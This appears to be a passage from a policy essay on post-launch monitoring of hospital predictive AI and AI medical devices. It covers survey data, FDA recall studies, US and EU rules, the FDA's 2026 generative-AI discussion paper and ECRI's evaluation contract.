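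In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after launch, but 58% had done so for most or all of them. About 30% of all hospitals therefore used predictive AI but did not report evaluating or monitoring most of their models. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 18% said they didn't know how many models they had evaluated or monitored, leaving about 3% that answered "none".

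The 2023 survey had no question about monitoring after launch, so there is no monitoring trend to report, but it did cover evaluation with a hospital's own data. The share of users that had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had checked them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients, rose from 44% to 57%. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) describes a separate analysis of the 2023 answers, with similar figures of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias.

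The 58% figure probably overstates continuous monitoring. Hospitals could count a single evaluation after launch, and nobody checked their answers. The survey also included billing and scheduling models with those that can injure someone. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as size and location, but hospitals that neglect their models may still have been less willing to reply.

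Hospital staff may not know when their AI tools are wrong. In 2026, the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI asked 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk, whether they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Thirty-one percent had, 34% had not and 35% were unsure (ECRI, 2026). Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a national rate. An organisation that monitors its AI tools effectively should have fewer managers who are unsure.

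### Staff, access and money

Monitoring requires data on patients' outcomes, access to the model and people with time to analyse both. Hospitals have the outcome data and developers have the model, so neither can easily monitor alone. We can use the survey to test roughly whether a shortage of staff and money contributes to the problem.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Uses predictive AI | Users that monitor most or all models |
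|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a group of hospitals | 86% | 62% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 53% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |

The gap between independent hospitals and members of a group is 24 percentage points, twice the gap between small and large hospitals. One analyst at a group's headquarters can monitor the same model for many hospitals, which may matter more than how many beds each hospital has. But these comparisons don't adjust for the many other ways in which hospitals in groups differ from independent ones.

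Paige Nong, who led the analysis that McDill describes, warns that hospitals with fewer resources buy off-the-shelf models, often designed for patients unlike their own. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them. But in the later survey, 79% of for-profit hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from outside developers other than their record supplier, and this group reported the most monitoring. Buying a model evidently doesn't prevent a hospital from monitoring it. The sample included only 222 for-profit hospitals, though, and if a few large chains answered for many of them, one chain's policy could have raised the monitoring figure considerably.

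Unclear responsibility may also contribute to unfinished monitoring. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made more than one group or person accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter of hospitals named four. Several reviewers can catch more mistakes than one, but each may assume that another is monitoring the model.

Developers and hospitals may also avoid monitoring because it reveals faults they must then fix or report. Evidence that this incentive changes behaviour is hard to find. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of AI devices but accounted for 92% of recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Listed companies may also have more customers and better systems for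 finding faults, in which case some of their recalls would reflect good monitoring. The data can't separate these explanations.

### What recalls reveal

Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked the FDA's recall records up to November 2024 for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, and 109 of the recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of all the recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

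Many AI devices are new, so recalls could look early only because later ones have not happened yet. The researchers accounted for this with a survival analysis and estimated that 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. The yearly rate of first recalls therefore falls by more than half after the first year. A hospital that installs a newly cleared device and waits a year to set up monitoring would miss the period when a fault is most likely to emerge.

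*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. It reports 43 recalled devices, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. The two studies used the same FDA list, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

Both teams asked whether better testing before approval leads to fewer recalls. In the first study, the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. In the second, the FDA had recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. The link was weaker after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Devices missing information about such studies had an estimated recall rate 1.4 times as high, but the plausible range was 0.8 to 3.5. These studies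 can't prove that testing prevents recalls, since careful developers may both test more and build better devices.

Recalls are an incomplete measure of bad recommendations. Ren and colleagues found that 12% of devices combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2% of standalone software, the group that includes most recommenders. Standalone software may be more reliable, or developers may fix it with updates that don't count as recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that recall data miss such fixes. A gradual fall in sensitivity at one hospital would be especially unlikely to lead to a recall if nobody there was measuring it.

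User reports did not give reliable warning either. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching problem report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in any of 18 European countries. Some matches may have been missed because names were recorded differently, but a hospital shouldn't wait for such reports before checking its own data.

### US rules on monitoring

US rules leave much of this monitoring optional. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues note that this route does not require a prospective test on people. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices on the FDA's list to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated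 on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission.

The FDA has not filled this gap with a general requirement to monitor. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that one group criticized the agency's draft guidance on AI devices for encouraging monitoring after launch without requiring it, and for not clearly outlining mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. A developer can therefore satisfy much of the guidance by writing a monitoring plan.

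Some recommenders are outside the FDA's device rules because in 2016 Congress excluded certain software that supports health professionals' decisions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the agency's January 2026 guidance on this exclusion, which depends partly on whether a professional can independently evaluate the software's output. The new guidance leaves more software outside the device rules than the previous version did. The FDA no longer intends to enforce those rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, but software that analyses medical images remains a device.

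The exemption relies on the user as a safeguard. A doctor can check a suggested dose if the software shows the guideline and measurements behind it, but a nurse who sees only a sepsis score of 40 can't check the score. Even people who can check a recommendation may not do so, as happened with the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram suggestions. Health Data Management reports that Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, also doubts how much protection a required human review of an X-ray provides. Hospitals need to audit whether reviewers catch serious errors, and this is at least as important for exempt software, because no regulator has examined it.

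Exempt software is also absent from the recall studies, which cover only devices on the FDA's list. According to a *Journal of the American Medical Association* summit report cited in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026), the health effects of AI tools often go unmeasured because evaluation is very difficult or no rule requires it.

### EU rules and their postponed dates

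The EU AI Act formally requires more. Developers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and follow a written monitoring plan. They prepare this plan as part of the technical documentation before putting the system on the market. An assessor can then check that the plan exists and makes sense, but requiring a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the monitor on a known fault.

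These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

Until then, medical recommenders that count as devices still fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers must already monitor their devices after sale and, as Ren and colleagues note, publish safety notices about corrective actions. Medical devices are therefore still supervised while the AI Act's specific requirements are postponed. The delay matters more for high-risk systems in fields with no such product law.

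### Should regulators accept more uncertainty at approval?

On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises its 26 questions. In one of the most disputed, the agency asks whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests, clinician review of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance.

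FDA has not proposed a rule. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page introducing the paper, describes the aim as gathering early input. Mondaq reports that Rick Abramson, director of the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so there is still time to settle the question before such devices become common.

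#### The case for earlier approval

Testing before launch can't cover everything people might ask a language model. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) reports that the FDA compares devices built on these models with doctors, who qualify through structured tests of knowledge and reasoning without facing every case they may later meet. A model may also change after approval, and years of testing would then describe a version no longer in use.

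Delay can harm patients too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association suggested that developers could submit detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, as part of a simpler route to clearance.

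A calculation with invented figures shows what the trade depends on. Suppose a year of extra testing would reveal whether a sepsis recommender is good or bad. A good one spares five patients a month from late treatment at a hospital, and a bad one causes ten more late treatments a month. The chance that it is bad is 20%. If regulators skip the extra year, the expected gain is:

0.80 × 5 × 12 = 48 patients treated in time

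If it takes T months to detect a bad recommender and remove it, the expected harm is:

0.20 × 10 × T = 2T patients treated late

Early approval is the better choice if T is less than 24 months. If a bad recommender did ten times as much harm, the limit would fall to 2.4 months. Monitoring that detects a fault in six weeks could make early approval worthwhile, but a monitoring plan that nobody carries out could not, because T would have no upper limit.

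#### Enforcement

T includes the time between finding a fault and acting on it. Of the 182 recalls that Lee, Kramer and colleagues counted, 108 were still open when the study ended, and 20 had been open for more than three years. These figures give little reason to assume that correction will be quick, although an open recall doesn't necessarily mean that patients are still exposed.

Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after launch to fill some gaps in the prelaunch evidence. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept this, perhaps because its reviewers doubt they could withdraw a device once hospitals have organized their work around it.

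Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the developer supplies confirming data. A device with no monitoring results would then have to leave the market when its clearance expired, whereas under an ordinary clearance it stays until the regulator intervenes. The regulator would still need a plan for patients whose care depended on the device.

#### Burden and funding

Monitoring also costs money. Healthcare Dive describes more than 100 comments on an earlier FDA consultation about measuring AI devices in use. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

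Even if manufacturers were responsible for monitoring, hospitals would still have to do some of the work because they have the diagnoses. Hospital staff would have to review charts and link each outcome to the right recommendation. If the rules didn't fund this work, the independent hospitals that monitor least now would probably find it hardest to comply. A manufacturer could then get good data from large hospital groups but almost none from the hospitals where its device is most likely to go unmonitored.

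#### Legal power

The FDA may not have the authority to impose the trade. Its page leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before launch fit existing processes but that some of the monitoring proposals may not. The lawyers writing for Mondaq think the overall approach would almost certainly need a change in the law.

If the FDA used its present powers to relax its requirements before approval, but Congress never passed the rest of the proposal, patients would bear the added uncertainty without the monitoring that was supposed to justify it. The FDA could reduce that risk by requiring applications to include a monitor that has already been built and tested. Lenz notes that the agency is already considering tests on past patients' data and silent running to evaluate devices before launch. Developers could plant faults during these tests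 to check whether the monitor detects them.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice on how to regulate these devices.

### The ECRI contract

In November 2026, Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management reported that he did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of participating hospitals.

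ECRI (2026) published more details of its project on 3 December. It will recruit hospitals across the US until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from their AI devices, and present the results in a public online tool. It will also test some devices itself. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the project can probably examine only a small share of them closely.

Most evidence now comes from developers or single hospitals, a weakness that independent measurements across many hospitals would address. These measurements could also give small hospitals a comparison that they can't afford to produce themselves. But hospitals that volunteer may be better staffed than others, so their results could make devices look more reliable than they are elsewhere. ECRI could check for this by recruiting independent and rural hospitals and reporting their results separately.

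A public dashboard would not replace a hospital's own alarms. If ECRI starts collecting the 12 months of data only after recruitment ends, the full analysis can't appear before spring 2028. ECRI also has no power to suspend a device under the published description, so hospitals, developers and the FDA would still have to act on what it finds.
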